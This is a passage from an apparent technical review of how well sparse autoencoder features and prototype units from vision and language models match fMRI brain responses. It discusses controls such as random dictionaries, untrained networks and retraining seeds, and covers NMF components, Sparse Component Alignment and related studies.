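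Choi and colleagues also found that an SAE can have the right directions and still get the activations wrong. One ReLU SAE had an average cosine of 0.98 with the true directions, but its feature activations had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true values. Keeping the same directions but finding the best activations for each input separately raised the correlation to 0.98. Both these activation errors and any faults in the dictionary affect a brain test that uses an SAE's activations.

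### Random features in CLIP

The vision evidence in Korznikov and colleagues' study comes from an appendix on CLIP. They compared published SAEs from layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 with SAEs of the same design whose weights were all random. For features active on fewer than 0.1% of images, they showed photographs from several points in the activation range, not just the top. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, so the difference was not always clear.

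The appendix contains only pictures, with no scores or blind ratings, so it can't show how large the difference is. The pictures are consistent with Klotz and colleagues' finding that the monosemanticity score barely separates trained SAEs from untrained ones. Neither result involves voxels, but together they mean that a brain-matched feature's coherent-looking top images need to be compared with those of a random feature.

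### A task where learned features win

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, found a much larger gap between learned and random features, again in language models. They match items written in two notations, such as a theorem written for two proof-checking programs. They run each version through Gemma-2-9B, compute its SAE features, and pick the candidate whose features are most similar. Features active on few items count for more, just as rare words do in a search engine.

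The researchers built a random encoder with the same number of features (131,072) and nearly the same average number active. Before running the test, they decided that the learned features would have to score higher than the random ones in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. The learned features scored higher in 16 of 17 and tied in the other. On one pair of proof languages, they scored 0.90 and the random ones 0.35, on a scale where 1 means that the correct match always ranks first. In a calibration sample, 11% of the random encoder's features were never active, which put it at a slight disadvantage, but that seems too small to explain the gap.

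But the advantage depended on the weighting. Without it, the learned features scored 0.49 on the same pair and the random ones 0.48. On Arabic terms matched to English ones, the learned features did worse, scoring 0.23 against the random ones' 0.37. This is because a few learned features are active almost everywhere. Features active on more than 1% of tokens contributed 56% to 91% of the similarity before weighting and at most 6% after.

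The same thing could happen in a brain comparison. RSA with cosine distances usually uses each feature's raw activation, so a few features that are active on most photographs could determine the score. A learned dictionary might then tie with a random one even if its rarer features were better. Researchers who compare the two should report RSA with and without weighting features by rarity.

### SAEs on untrained networks

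A random dictionary tests what the SAE has learned, while an untrained network tests whether the features reflect what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a language model describe each feature, and measured how well the description identified the words on which the feature was active.

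The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but trained networks did better in smaller models. Scores were near chance only in a further control, where the researchers replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time the word occurred. This suggests that an SAE can find interpretable features in a random network because the network still gives the same word a similar pattern of activity each time.

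The features differed in a way the scores did not capture. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as expected of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few words. An SAE on a random network may therefore describe the network correctly while mostly capturing the structure of the text.

Photographs contain structure such as edges, colours and textures, and an untrained vision network would preserve some of it. In Canatar and colleagues' data, training a vision network made little difference in V1 but a clear difference in IT, and Dipani and Ratan Murty found no strictly category-selective units in untrained networks. An SAE on an untrained network might therefore match early visual voxels almost as well as one on a trained network, so this control is especially important there. It would be more surprising if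 the two SAEs matched FFA voxels equally well.

### Features that disappear with a new seed

Even an SAE that beats both controls may have divided the model's activity in an arbitrary way. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the language model GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. They then checked whether each of the 16,384 features in one SAE reappeared in the other 95, counting a match when two features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of the features reappeared in nearly all of them, and about 10% in almost none.

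A cosine of 0.7 is a lenient threshold. In the earlier example with faces and text, the mixed feature $u$ has a cosine of 0.71 with the face feature $f$, so it would count as the face feature reappearing. Gerasimov and colleagues found fewer stable features under stricter thresholds.

The features that seldom reappeared were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. The researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for their lower activity, and this still harmed GPT-2's predictions less. Even with longer training, about 8% were still unstable after ten billion tokens. Most of the stable features vanished when GPT-2 had random weights, so stability also separated trained from random networks, which the description scores of Heap and colleagues often failed to do.

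Although the unstable features changed between seeds, the subspace they spanned was similar each time. In the earlier example, one SAE might learn $f$ and $t$ and another $u$ and $v$, but both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

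In GPT-2, the shared subspace is much less specific than a plane. The unstable features had an effective dimension of more than 450, about 60% of the layer's 768 activations. A random direction would have over half of its squared length in a subspace that large. The finding shows that the unstable features aren't pure noise, but it reveals little about what they represent.

Vision SAEs may be even less stable. Choi and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP ViT-B/16 from three seeds, and only about 4,000 of the 12,288 features in a ReLU SAE had close counterparts in the other two runs. SAE-BrainMap used the same CLIP model, number of features per layer and basic type of SAE, but trained on different parts of the model's output. If its SAEs are similarly unstable, a second run would replace most of the features from which it chose one for each voxel. By contrast, Gerasimov and colleagues found almost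 no unstable features in ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2, so stability figures from language models are a poor guide to vision.

### Splitting and absorption

Two dictionaries can also differ because they describe the same thing at different levels of detail. In *feature splitting*, several narrow features replace a broad one, usually as the dictionary grows. In *absorption*, a broad feature stops activating on some of its own examples because a narrower feature already covers them. For example, a face feature might not activate on bearded men if the dictionary also has a feature for beards.

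Choi and colleagues give an example of splitting in CLIP. With one of their methods, a small dictionary had one feature for golden retrievers, while a dictionary four times as large had six related features for details such as fur, tails and puppies. Most evidence on absorption comes from language models. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Matryoshka SAEs show less absorption in tests based on the first letters of words, but they did no better than other types on models of board games, where the true features are known.

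Both effects can change a voxel's best match without changing what the dictionary contains. Suppose that 10% of photographs show faces, and that a voxel responds equally to all of them and to no others. A feature with the same response pattern has a correlation of 1 with the voxel. If absorption makes the feature inactive on a quarter of the faces, the correlation falls to 0.85. If six features each cover a separate sixth of the faces, each has a correlation of only about 0.39. Ridge regression could still predict the voxel almost perfectly by adding the features together. A larger dictionary may therefore score worse on single-feature matching but not on regression, even if it describes the model equally well.

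### Making dictionaries more stable

Fel and colleagues (2025) proposed *archetypal SAEs* to make dictionaries for vision models more stable. As Choi and colleagues describe it, each feature direction must lie in the convex hull of the activations, meaning it must be a weighted average of activations the model produces. In the four-image example, this would rule out $v$, because it has a negative amount of text and no weighted average of the four images does. It would still allow $u$, which points in the same direction as the magazine cover, so the constraint removes some wrong dictionaries but cannot guarantee the right one.

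Choi and colleagues changed the encoder instead. Their method, ConSDL, repeatedly adjusts the sparse activations for each input to find the best ones, and penalises features that are active together and point in similar directions. On CLIP, it raised the number of features with close counterparts in other runs from about 4,000 to 9,000.

A dictionary can be stable across training runs and still be wrong. Principal components, for example, hardly change from run to run, but there is no reason to expect each one to be a concept. In Choi and colleagues' artificial data, more stable dictionaries did tend to be closer to the truth (correlation 0.90). But when they ran their method on CLIP without the method's two refinements, it produced a very stable dictionary in which three quarters of the features were duplicates. An unstable feature may also still be meaningful. Colin and colleagues found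 that people could locate many vision-model features that a second SAE did not reproduce.

### A seed test for brain matches

Scores can stay nearly the same while much of the dictionary changes. In Choi and colleagues' tests on CLIP, accuracy at identifying image categories from a few features varied by about 0.01 between seeds, although two thirds of the ReLU SAE's features had no close counterpart under a different seed. Perhaps the useful features were all in the stable third, or different features identified the same categories each time. The scores alone don't show which, and a voxel score that was stable across seeds wouldn't either.

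To find out, researchers could train two SAEs, A and B, on the same layer from different seeds. For each voxel, they would choose the best feature in A using one set of photographs. They would then find that feature's closest counterpart in B by comparing directions and activations, without using brain data. Finally, they would choose B's own best feature for the voxel and score all three features on new photographs. The table gives three possible results, with made-up correlations.

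| A's best feature | B's best feature | Counterpart in B of A's feature | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 | The same feature recurs and matches the voxel |
| 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.09 | Both SAEs match the voxel, but with different features |
| 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 | A's match depended on how its training happened to divide the activity |

A counterpart's score needs to be compared with the score expected by chance, since even two random dictionaries contain some similar directions. In the earlier illustration with 100 equal dimensions, the closest counterpart of a random direction had a cosine of about 0.38 with it. That counterpart would keep about 38% of the match on average, which gives the 0.09 in the table. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, matched features across three seeds and computed the same score for pairs of random dictionaries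 to provide a chance level. It also fixed its main predictions and thresholds before training the networks used for the final test.

If the counterparts scored near chance while both SAEs matched the voxels equally well, researchers could then test groups of features. They could predict each voxel from the twenty features in A closest to the chosen one, and again from the twenty features in B closest to it. If both groups predicted the voxel equally well, and better than twenty random directions from the same neighbourhood of activation space, the brain data would support a subspace common to both SAEs, but not either SAE's way of dividing it into features. If the random directions did just as well, the test would give no reason to favour the SAEs' features over arbitrary directions in that part of the layer.

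Two seeds would be too few, because the result could depend on one unusual run. Using ten would be feasible because Choi and colleagues trained each of their vision SAEs with a single pass through 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and the brain recordings already exist.

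## Comparing features with components found in the brain data

Retraining an SAE can produce a different set of axes for the same layer. Voxels are questionable axes too, because their borders depend on where the scanner's grid falls, so there is no obvious reason for a feature to match one voxel rather than a mixture of several. An alternative is to separate the brain responses into components, use those as the axes, and test whether a model's features match them.

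### Components of three visual streams

*Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) separated the NSD responses of four people in this way and analysed three broad pathways in the higher visual cortex. Neuroscientists associate the ventral stream with recognising objects, the lateral stream with motion and social information, and the dorsal stream with visually guided action.

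For each stream, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates the response of voxel $v$ to image $i$ as a sum over a few components:

$$y_{iv} \approx \sum_{c=1}^{20} h_{ic}\, w_{cv}, \qquad h_{ic} \geq 0,\; w_{cv} \geq 0$$

Here $h_{ic}$ is how strongly image $i$ drives component $c$, and $w_{cv}$ is how much that component contributes to the voxel. This resembles an SAE's decoder, but there are only 20 components, and the weights must be non-negative as well as the activations.

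NMF is axis-dependent because its weights cannot be negative. Rotating the voxels into arbitrary mixtures would not change how the components found by principal component analysis (PCA) respond to the images, because PCA allows weights of either sign. But it would make some of NMF's weights negative, so NMF would generally have to find different components.

Marvi and colleagues used a Bayesian version of NMF, which assumes in advance that small values of $h$ and $w$ are more likely than large ones. The method relies on random sampling, so its results vary slightly between runs. They ran it 50 times per person, discarded components that did not recur, sorted the rest into 20 clusters and took the median of each cluster. They then interpreted the components that were most consistent across the four people. They took the number 20 from an earlier study of the ventral stream and report similar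 results with 10 to 30 clusters.

NMF uses no labels, so the researchers compared each component's responses to 1,000 photographs with people's ratings of those photographs, such as how prominent faces were, to find out what the component represented.

| Stream | Components, with their correlation with the ratings |
|---|---|
| Ventral | Faces 0.80, bodies 0.70, scenes 0.63, food 0.60, text 0.44 |
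| Lateral | Implied motion 0.66, group interactions 0.45, hand actions 0.45, reachable spaces 0.31, scenes 0.30 |
| Dorsal | Implied motion 0.43, scenes 0.39 |

The food component is the best argument for this approach. The NSD's localizer has no food category, so it could not have revealed a preference for food. Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher found the component in 2022 with the same kind of analysis, and Marvi and colleagues found it again.

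But the photographs also influence which components NMF finds. NMF finds patterns that account for much of the variation in the responses, and food is common in COCO. If COCO had few pictures of food, NMF might not have found a food component in the same cortex. *Representation Biases* describes a similar problem in artificial networks, where a feature can dominate the activity because it is simple or common in the data, not because it is important. The label "food" is also approximate. Ratings of food explain about 36% of the variance in the component, and noise may not account for all the rest.

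### Sparse Component Alignment

Marvi and colleagues then used the components to compare brains with networks, in a method they call Sparse Component Alignment (SCA). It has four steps:

1. Run NMF on the voxels of one stream, and separately on the units of a network layer, with the same photographs.
2. In each run, assign every photograph to the component that responds to it most strongly.
3. For every pair of photographs, calculate how often they have the same top component across the 50 runs:

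$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{n=1}^{50} \mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{top}_n(i) = \operatorname{top}_n(j)\big]$$

4. Correlate the brain's matrix $M$ with the network's.

Suppose a portrait always drives a face component most, and a pizza always drives a food component most. A photograph of someone eating pizza drives both, with the food component ahead in 35 of 50 runs and the face component ahead in the other 15. The photograph's entry in $M$ is then 0.7 with the pizza and 0.3 with the portrait, and the entry for the portrait and the pizza is 0.

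In simulations, SCA scores fell when the researchers rotated the data by 2 to 9 degrees, and fell further when the rotation involved more of the axes. Under RSA, the rotated data were nearly identical to the original.

The researchers applied SCA and the standard measures to six trained networks and an untrained one. The next table gives the scores for AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet labels. The other trained networks showed similar patterns.

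| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear encoding model | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| Linear encoding model, untrained AlexNet | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.120 |
| RSA | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| SCA | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

A network trained only to name objects scores as high for the lateral stream as for the ventral stream under the encoding model, and even higher for the dorsal stream. Under SCA, the ventral stream scores three to four times as high as the other two, whose scores are close to those of an untrained network. Marvi and colleagues conclude that image-trained networks share axes of tuning with the ventral stream, and that standard measures don't detect this because they give the same score when the axes are rotated.

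The results only partly support that explanation. RSA is also largely insensitive to rotation, yet its score for the ventral stream is more than 1.5 times as high as for the other streams. The researchers also ran an axis-dependent test, matching the same components one to one, and found only modest similarity in all three streams. So axis dependence alone does not distinguish the streams in these data. Part of the effect must come from sorting the photographs by their top component. Using the components in place of voxels and units in the standard measures changed the pattern somewhat but did not reproduce the SCA result.

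An analysis without NMF provides better support for the role of axes. Khosla and Williams applied soft matching directly to the NSD's voxels and four networks trained on ImageNet labels. Encoding scores were again similar across networks and streams, whereas soft-matching scores were highest in the ventral stream for every network. In that stream, they were also higher for convolutional networks than for transformers.

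A high SCA score is a fairly easy standard for a dictionary to meet, because SCA records only which photographs belong together under about 20 headings. A network could score well by separating people, food, text and scenes. The scores are also raw correlations, so a stream whose components vary more from run to run could score lower for that reason alone.

### SAEs trained on brain responses

Twenty components can't capture much detail. In *BrainExplore*, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) looked for finer ones by training SAEs on the fMRI responses themselves. They analysed each brain region of each NSD participant separately. For comparison, they used individual voxels, PCA, NMF and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for components that vary independently.

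This produced far too many components for people to inspect, so the researchers automated the labelling. A vision-language model captioned the top photographs of the most coherent components, and a language model proposed what each set had in common. Merging duplicates left about 1,300 concepts. For every photograph, CLIP shortlisted 300 of these, and a vision-language model then checked each one, repeating the check if the first answer was yes.

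To score a component for a concept, the researchers took the 0.2% of photographs that activate the component most and calculated the share labeled with that concept. They increased the scores for rare concepts by up to a factor of two. They used half the photographs to choose a component's concept and the other half to score it. The table shows how many concepts scored above 0.5 with at least one component, averaged over the eight participants.

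| Method | Measured responses only | With predicted responses |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels | 42 | 86 |
| PCA | 20 | 78 |
| NMF | 19 | 61 |
| ICA | 11 | 207 |
| SAE | 104 | 219 |
| SAE and ICA together | 105 | 250 |

On measured responses alone, SAEs found more than twice as many concepts as any other single method. They also produced many more components than ICA, which gave them more chances to match a concept. The number of components can't fully explain the lead, because voxels are also very numerous and did much worse. However, the paper's baselines do not include a random dictionary, which would show how much of the lead came from learning.

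Sparsity helped, but less than one might expect. Among autoencoders with the largest dictionaries, those trained without a sparsity penalty covered 18.2% of the concepts, and those with the strongest penalty covered 25.0%. These figures come from the photographs that the researchers used to choose settings, so they are probably a little high.

The SAEs' lead over ICA also depends on how many SAEs the researchers combined. A single ICA model covered more concepts than a single SAE (18.1% against 15.7%) when both were trained on measured and predicted responses. It also covered more when the researchers selected the top photographs from measured responses alone (10.4% against 5.6%).

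### Predicted responses

The main obstacle to using these components to validate a vision model is that they come partly from predicted brain responses. Each participant provided about 10,000 measured responses. Wasserman and colleagues added about 120,000 predicted responses to photographs that no participant had seen, using an image-to-fMRI encoder, a network trained to predict brain activity from pictures. The encoder can predict only variation that its own features capture. If those features separate surfing from tennis, the predicted responses may separate them too, even where the brain does so only weakly. Matching such a component to an SAE feature from a similar vision model would then partly compare one network with another.

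The researchers limited this risk by giving the SAEs equal numbers of measured and predicted responses in each training batch, and by checking their interpretations on measured responses. The final score is still an average of the two kinds. Comparing two of their tables gives a rough idea of how much the predictions changed the components, although the tables may not cover the same participants. Adding predicted responses to the training data raised ICA's coverage on measured photographs from about 1% to about 10%, while the coverage of the combined SAEs stayed at about 8%. Predicted responses contain no scanner noise, so ICA may have found real components that noise had hidden, but it may also have found components that come from the encoder. Repeating the analysis with an encoder built on a very different network would help distinguish these explanations.

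The choice of photographs may also have shaped the components. Those found in the body area EBA include components for surfing, tennis, frisbee and tooth brushing. COCO's 80 object categories include surfboards, tennis rackets, frisbees and toothbrushes, and the extra photographs also came from COCO. A component for surfing might reflect a real distinction in the cortex, or it might arise because COCO's surfing pictures all show similar postures against water.

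Agreement between people does not rule this out, since all eight participants saw photographs from the same collection. For pairs of people, the concepts found in the FFA had an overlap of 0.73, which was not significantly higher than when the researchers assigned regions to people at random. Only the EBA and the OPA, a place area, had significantly higher overlap for pairs, although more regions did when the comparison covered all eight people.

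### Whether voxel axes mean anything

All of these methods start from voxels, and a voxel pools many neurons. Suppose 10% of the neurons in a patch of cortex respond to faces and are scattered at random, and each voxel contains 100,000 neurons. The share of face neurons would be 10% in every voxel, give or take about 0.1 percentage points. The voxels would respond almost identically, and no decomposition could recover the face neurons from them.

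Voxels can have meaningful axes only if neurons with similar preferences lie close together. They evidently do in places such as the FFA, or fMRI would not have found a face area. A voxel's axis therefore depends on how the cortex is laid out as well as on what its neurons respond to, and fMRI may miss a property that matters to the brain but has no patch of cortex of its own.

When neurons do cluster, NMF can sometimes separate populations that voxels mix. For example, one voxel might respond to the portrait, book page, magazine cover and empty beach as $3f + t$ and another as $f + 3t$, where $f$ stands for faces and $t$ for text. NMF could explain both voxels with the components $f$ and $t$, or equally well with the two voxels' own responses, because all the values would be non-negative either way. Adding a voxel that responds to faces alone rules out the mixed components as an exact solution,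 because building that voxel from them would take weights of $\tfrac{3}{8}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{8}$, and NMF does not allow negative weights. NMF works best when some voxels contain mostly one population and some photographs drive mostly one population.

Recordings from inside the brain avoid some of the pooling. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* found that 41% of responsive channels in the left fusiform gyrus and 44% in the right responded along an axis in a deep network's feature space. One channel's axis ran from natural to artificial objects. The researchers found each axis by regression, so the result shows that such channels have a preferred direction. It doesn't show that other people's brains or other networks use the same one.

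Non-negative components are also a poor fit for some neurons. According to *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, many neurons in the monkey visual cortex respond in a graded way along an axis, with one kind of image raising their activity above baseline and another lowering it below baseline. NMF or an SAE would have to represent the two ends of the axis as separate components, so neither component would match the neuron over its whole range.

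### Privileged axes

The case for matching features to the brain would be stronger if brains and networks tended to develop the same axes. Researchers call an axis privileged if it recurs across systems more reliably than arbitrary rotations of the same activity. Khosla and colleagues report privileged axes in several kinds of brain data and in convolutional networks. The axes agreed between people, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. The researchers also report that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring than rotated ones.

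De Varda and colleagues compared the original axes with randomly rotated ones. They also searched for the rotation that matched the target best on training data, because how strongly the original axes are privileged depends on how well the best possible axes would do. When the target was another language model, the original axes scored 0.27, the random ones scored 0.25, and the best rotation scored much higher. They describe the original axes in visual cortex and convolutional networks as much closer to the best rotation, citing the full version of the study by Khosla and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

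Some evidence suggests that good axes help a network do its task. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, 2025) trained 180 small image classifiers either to match the axes of a reference network or to avoid them. For every layer, the matching networks classified images more accurately, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. However, the researchers measured agreement with soft matching, which also depends on which images a layer treats as similar. A network trained to avoid a match may therefore have lost useful information as well as useful axes. A fairer comparison would keep the similarities between images fixed and change only the axes.

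Chen and Bonner (2026), in *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, argue that principal components, rather than single units, are the natural basis for describing what a ResNet-50 learns. They followed the network through its training on ImageNet. The components with the most variance were almost complete after one pass through the data, while those with less variance kept developing, some until the end of training. They found no such order among individual units.

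The two groups use different criteria, so both could be right. A unit that combines components learned early and late would have no distinctive learning schedule, but it could still recur in another network. Chen and Bonner's result is a good reason to use principal components in a study of learning. It doesn't show that a second network or a brain would have the same components, which is what Khosla and colleagues tested.

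If a network's original units already share axes with the visual cortex, as the evidence for privileged axes suggests, an SAE feature may match the brain because it resembles one of those units. A convincing test would have to show that SAE features match brain components better than both raw units and random directions do. Replication by other groups would also be valuable, because much of the evidence comes from overlapping teams. Khosla co-authored the work on soft matching, SCA and privileged axes.

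### What a match with an SAE feature would show

If a CLIP feature correlated at 0.80 with the ventral face component on new photographs, it would be much stronger evidence that CLIP and the brain share an axis than an accurate ridge regression is, because rotating the dictionary would usually destroy the match. But people's ratings of face prominence also correlate at 0.80 with that component, so a feature that only detected visible faces could match it equally well.

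To learn more, researchers could remove the ratings' contribution from both the feature and the component. If the feature correlated at 0.90 with the ratings, the correlation between what remained would be

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.90 \times 0.80}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.90^2)(1 - 0.80^2)}} \approx 0.31$$

A correlation of this size on new photographs would mean that the feature and the component both respond to something the ratings didn't capture, perhaps animal faces. They could also both be responding to collars, so researchers would still need edited photographs to tell which.

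The random control also matters more for components than for voxels. A component combines many voxels, so it should be less noisy than a single voxel, and the best weighted sum of a layer's activations might correlate with it at 0.8. In a layer with 100 equal dimensions, the best of 12,288 random directions would then correlate with the component at about 0.30 without any learning.

Matching labels would be weaker evidence than matching responses to the same images. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, 2024) derived dimensions separately from people's similarity judgments and from a network. The network's dimensions looked interpretable but differed substantially from the human ones when the two were compared directly. Similarly, a feature and a brain component both labeled "food" could rank photographs of food quite differently.

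Components also cover very little of a dictionary. Even if 20 components each matched a different feature, more than 99.8% of 12,288 features would have no match. The SAEs in *BrainExplore* offer thousands of finer targets, but it is less certain that those targets exist in the brain. Researchers might do better to start with features that recur across models. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) reduced 162 models to small sets of non-negative dimensions and found that models with more of the widely shared dimensions better predicted activity in the monkey area IT. This correlation across models makes shared dimensions promising candidates, but it doesn't show that any particular one exists in the brain.

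No study seems to have directly compared a vision model's SAE features with components derived from brain data yet. Marvi and colleagues compared brain components with NMF components of networks. Longon and colleagues used soft matching only between networks, and Mao matched features to voxels.

SCA would need changes before anyone could use it for this purpose. With 24,576 features, few pairs of photographs would have the same top feature, so the matrix would be almost empty. If one feature were strongly active on nearly every photograph, the matrix would instead be almost full. Matching single features to components would be simpler, with raw units, random dictionaries and retrained SAEs as controls.

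## Selectivity for faces, places, words and orientation

It is simpler to compare features with the known preferences of brain regions than with components. If the features that best predict a face region have faces in their top images, they at least agree with what neuroscientists already know about the region. In *Prototypes of the Mind*, Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026) compared three descriptions of the vision model DINOv3 in this way: an SAE, principal components and a new kind of unit that they call a prototype. The prototypes fitted the regions best. The SAE's top features for the face area OFA showed a mixture of faces and text, and the principal components showed no clear categories.

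### How the prototype model works

DINOv3 divides a picture into 16 × 16 patches and produces 768 activations for each. Chen and colleagues train a second network on these activations. It merges neighbouring patches into an 8 × 8 grid and passes them through four attention blocks, in which each patch takes in information from the patches before it, row by row. This gives a vector $\mathbf{h}_m$ for patch $m$. The network compares $\mathbf{h}_m$ with 1,000 learned prototype vectors $\mathbf{p}_j$, keeps the 128 with the highest similarity $s_{mj}$, and turns those similarities into shares that add up to 1:

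$$\alpha_{mj} = \frac{\exp(s_{mj})}{\sum_{l \in \text{top }128}\exp(s_{ml})}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}_m = \sum_{j} \alpha_{mj}\,\mathbf{p}_j$$

A decoder then learns to predict DINOv3's activations for the next patch from $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_m$ and the patches before it. All of this training uses COCO photographs, without labels or brain data. To predict a voxel's response, the model weights the 64 positions with a small attention layer, averages the shares using those weights, and maps the 1,000 averages to the response with a linear regression.

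An SAE reconstructs a layer's activations, so its features describe that layer, while the prototypes describe the output of four more trained blocks. The prototypes are also trained to predict what comes next, so one might be active on a plate because food usually appears beside it. A good result for the prototypes therefore doesn't show that DINOv3 itself contains such features.

### Where the higher score comes from

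The average correlation with the NSD responses across eight regions was 0.338 for DINOv3's raw features and 0.394 (70% of the noise ceiling) for the prototypes. Prototypes also raised the average for two other vision models, but in an appendix that covers twelve regions, they lowered both models' scores for the retrosplenial cortex, a place region.

Part of the increase may come from the attention layer. Adeli (2025), in *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses*, argues that fixed weights for each position suit only early visual areas, because a face region needs information from wherever the face is. Adeli's encoder uses attention to select that information, and Chen and colleagues report that their prototypes reach 88% of its score. They describe their raw baseline only as a linear prediction from DINOv3's features, so the prototypes may have had a way to handle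 changes in position that the baseline lacked.

The four extra blocks also add nonlinear steps, and training on COCO, the source of the NSD's photographs, adapts the prototypes to that collection. Either could improve predictions even if the individual prototypes were meaningless. A simple control would freeze the 1,000 prototypes at random values and train everything else as before. If the score stayed near 0.394, that would suggest that learning the prototypes contributes little to it.

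The comparison with the SAE is harder to assess. An appendix states that the prototypes predict brain responses better than an SAE does, but the tables of scores don't include an SAE, so the only evidence shown against it is pictures. The paper also doesn't give the SAE's size or sparsity.

### Comparing dictionaries by their top images

For three regions, Chen and colleagues showed the top images of the five prototypes and the five SAE features with the largest regression weights. The prototypes' top images were close-up faces for the OFA and sports scenes for the body area EBA. The SAE features' top images were faces and text for the OFA, close-up faces and fairly still animals for the EBA, and mostly outdoor scenes for the place area PPA, which fits that region.

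Readers have to judge by eye how coherent these sets are. The comparison also depends on how the researchers chose the images. For each prototype, they took the 50 photographs with the highest activity and used CLIP to pick 20 that shared a theme. For the principal components, they describe showing just the top 20. When they skipped the CLIP step for some prototypes, the images changed but the themes did not, so the selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference in coherence. Ratings from people who didn't know which method had produced each set would still make the comparison more convincing.

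Ranking features by weight is also a problem, because a weight depends on the feature's scale. A feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a weight of 1 ranks above one with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.3, although it moves the prediction only a third as much. SAE features can differ greatly in scale, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling them. Some of the SAE's odd top features might rank highly only because they are weakly active.

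Even if the ranking were correct, the top prototypes would explain only part of a prediction. In the first participant, the four top prototypes for the PPA predicted its voxels with a correlation of 0.126, compared with 0.424 for all 1,000. The four therefore account for roughly 9% of the variance that the full model explains, so the scene pictures shown for the PPA illustrate only a small part of what the model uses to predict that region. For one part of the FFA, the figure is about 37%.

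A full set of principal components is a rotation of DINOv3's activations (apart from a shift in the average), so their failure can't be due to missing information. It is due to the choice of axes, which is what a test of dictionaries should detect. But principal components are a weak baseline, since there is little reason to expect each one to represent a single category. Non-negative components or random directions followed by a ReLU would make a harder test.

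### Predicted responses to redrawn pictures

Chen and colleagues also trained an image generator to redraw a picture from its prototype activations, then changed the activations of the 20 prototypes with the largest weights for face regions. Setting these activations to zero removed faces and left most of the picture intact. Increasing them added shapes like eyes and mouths to other objects. Klotz and colleagues had instead edited a picture and checked whether the feature responded. Both experiments are better evidence of what a feature tracks than the images that activate it most, although redrawing a picture does not change DINOv3's own computation.

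The researchers then passed the redrawn pictures through their encoding model. Increasing the face prototypes raised the predicted response of face regions by 0.81 in relative terms, compared with 0.24 for randomly chosen prototypes. For body regions, the increases were 0.61 and 0.16.

These responses are the encoding model's predictions, because the researchers scanned nobody for this experiment. They used the same model to select the prototypes, by their large positive weights, and to score the resulting pictures. Adding those prototypes should therefore raise the predicted response whether or not a real face region would respond. The gap mainly shows that the prototype network can detect the added prototypes in the generated pictures. A second encoding model, built on a different vision model, would provide an easy independent check. A stronger test would be to show people the pictures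 in a scanner, as researchers have done with images made from ordinary network features.

### Features that match through their company

Co-occurrence is a problem for every method in this comparison. Just as collars come with faces in ordinary photographs, faces come with bodies, and food comes with tables and plates. Suppose that 30% of photographs show a body, that two thirds of those also show a face, and that no face appears without a body. If a voxel responds only to faces, a feature that detects only bodies will correlate with it at

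$$\frac{0.20 - 0.20 \times 0.30}{\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.80 \times 0.30 \times 0.70}} \approx 0.76$$

Only the 10% of photographs with a body but no face distinguish this feature from a face detector. If researchers look only at photographs with bodies, the feature is always on, so it cannot predict differences in the voxel's response.

That check needs labels for faces, which COCO doesn't provide. *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* labelled the NSD's 1,000 shared photographs by hand, recording whether each showed a face, a body or food, and how close the objects looked. A study of SAE features could use such labels to test each match within groups of similar photographs.

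In *Brain Mapping with Dense Features*, Luo, Yeung and colleagues (2024) instead try to find the part of a photograph that a voxel responds to. Their method, BrainSAIL, starts with an ordinary encoding model fitted to a vision model's summary of each whole photograph. It then changes the vision model's last attention layer so that patch vectors are comparable with the summary, and applies the voxel's weights to each patch separately. This produces a map of the patches that raise the predicted response. Averaging over shifted and mirrored copies of the photograph removes stray bright spots from the map.

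To check the maps, Luo and colleagues took the 100 test photographs that activated each region most. They compared the region's map of each photograph with maps that CLIP produced for captions about faces, places, bodies, words and food. They then recorded the category of the best-matching caption. The table gives the percentage of photographs in each category, averaged over four participants.

| Brain region | Face | Place | Body | Word | Food |
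|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 47 | 2 | 23 | 5 | 24 |
| Place | 2 | 80 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Body | 12 | 2 | 49 | 7 | 31 |
| Word | 11 | 10 | 20 | 29 | 31 |
| Food | 2 | 8 | 5 | 20 | 65 |

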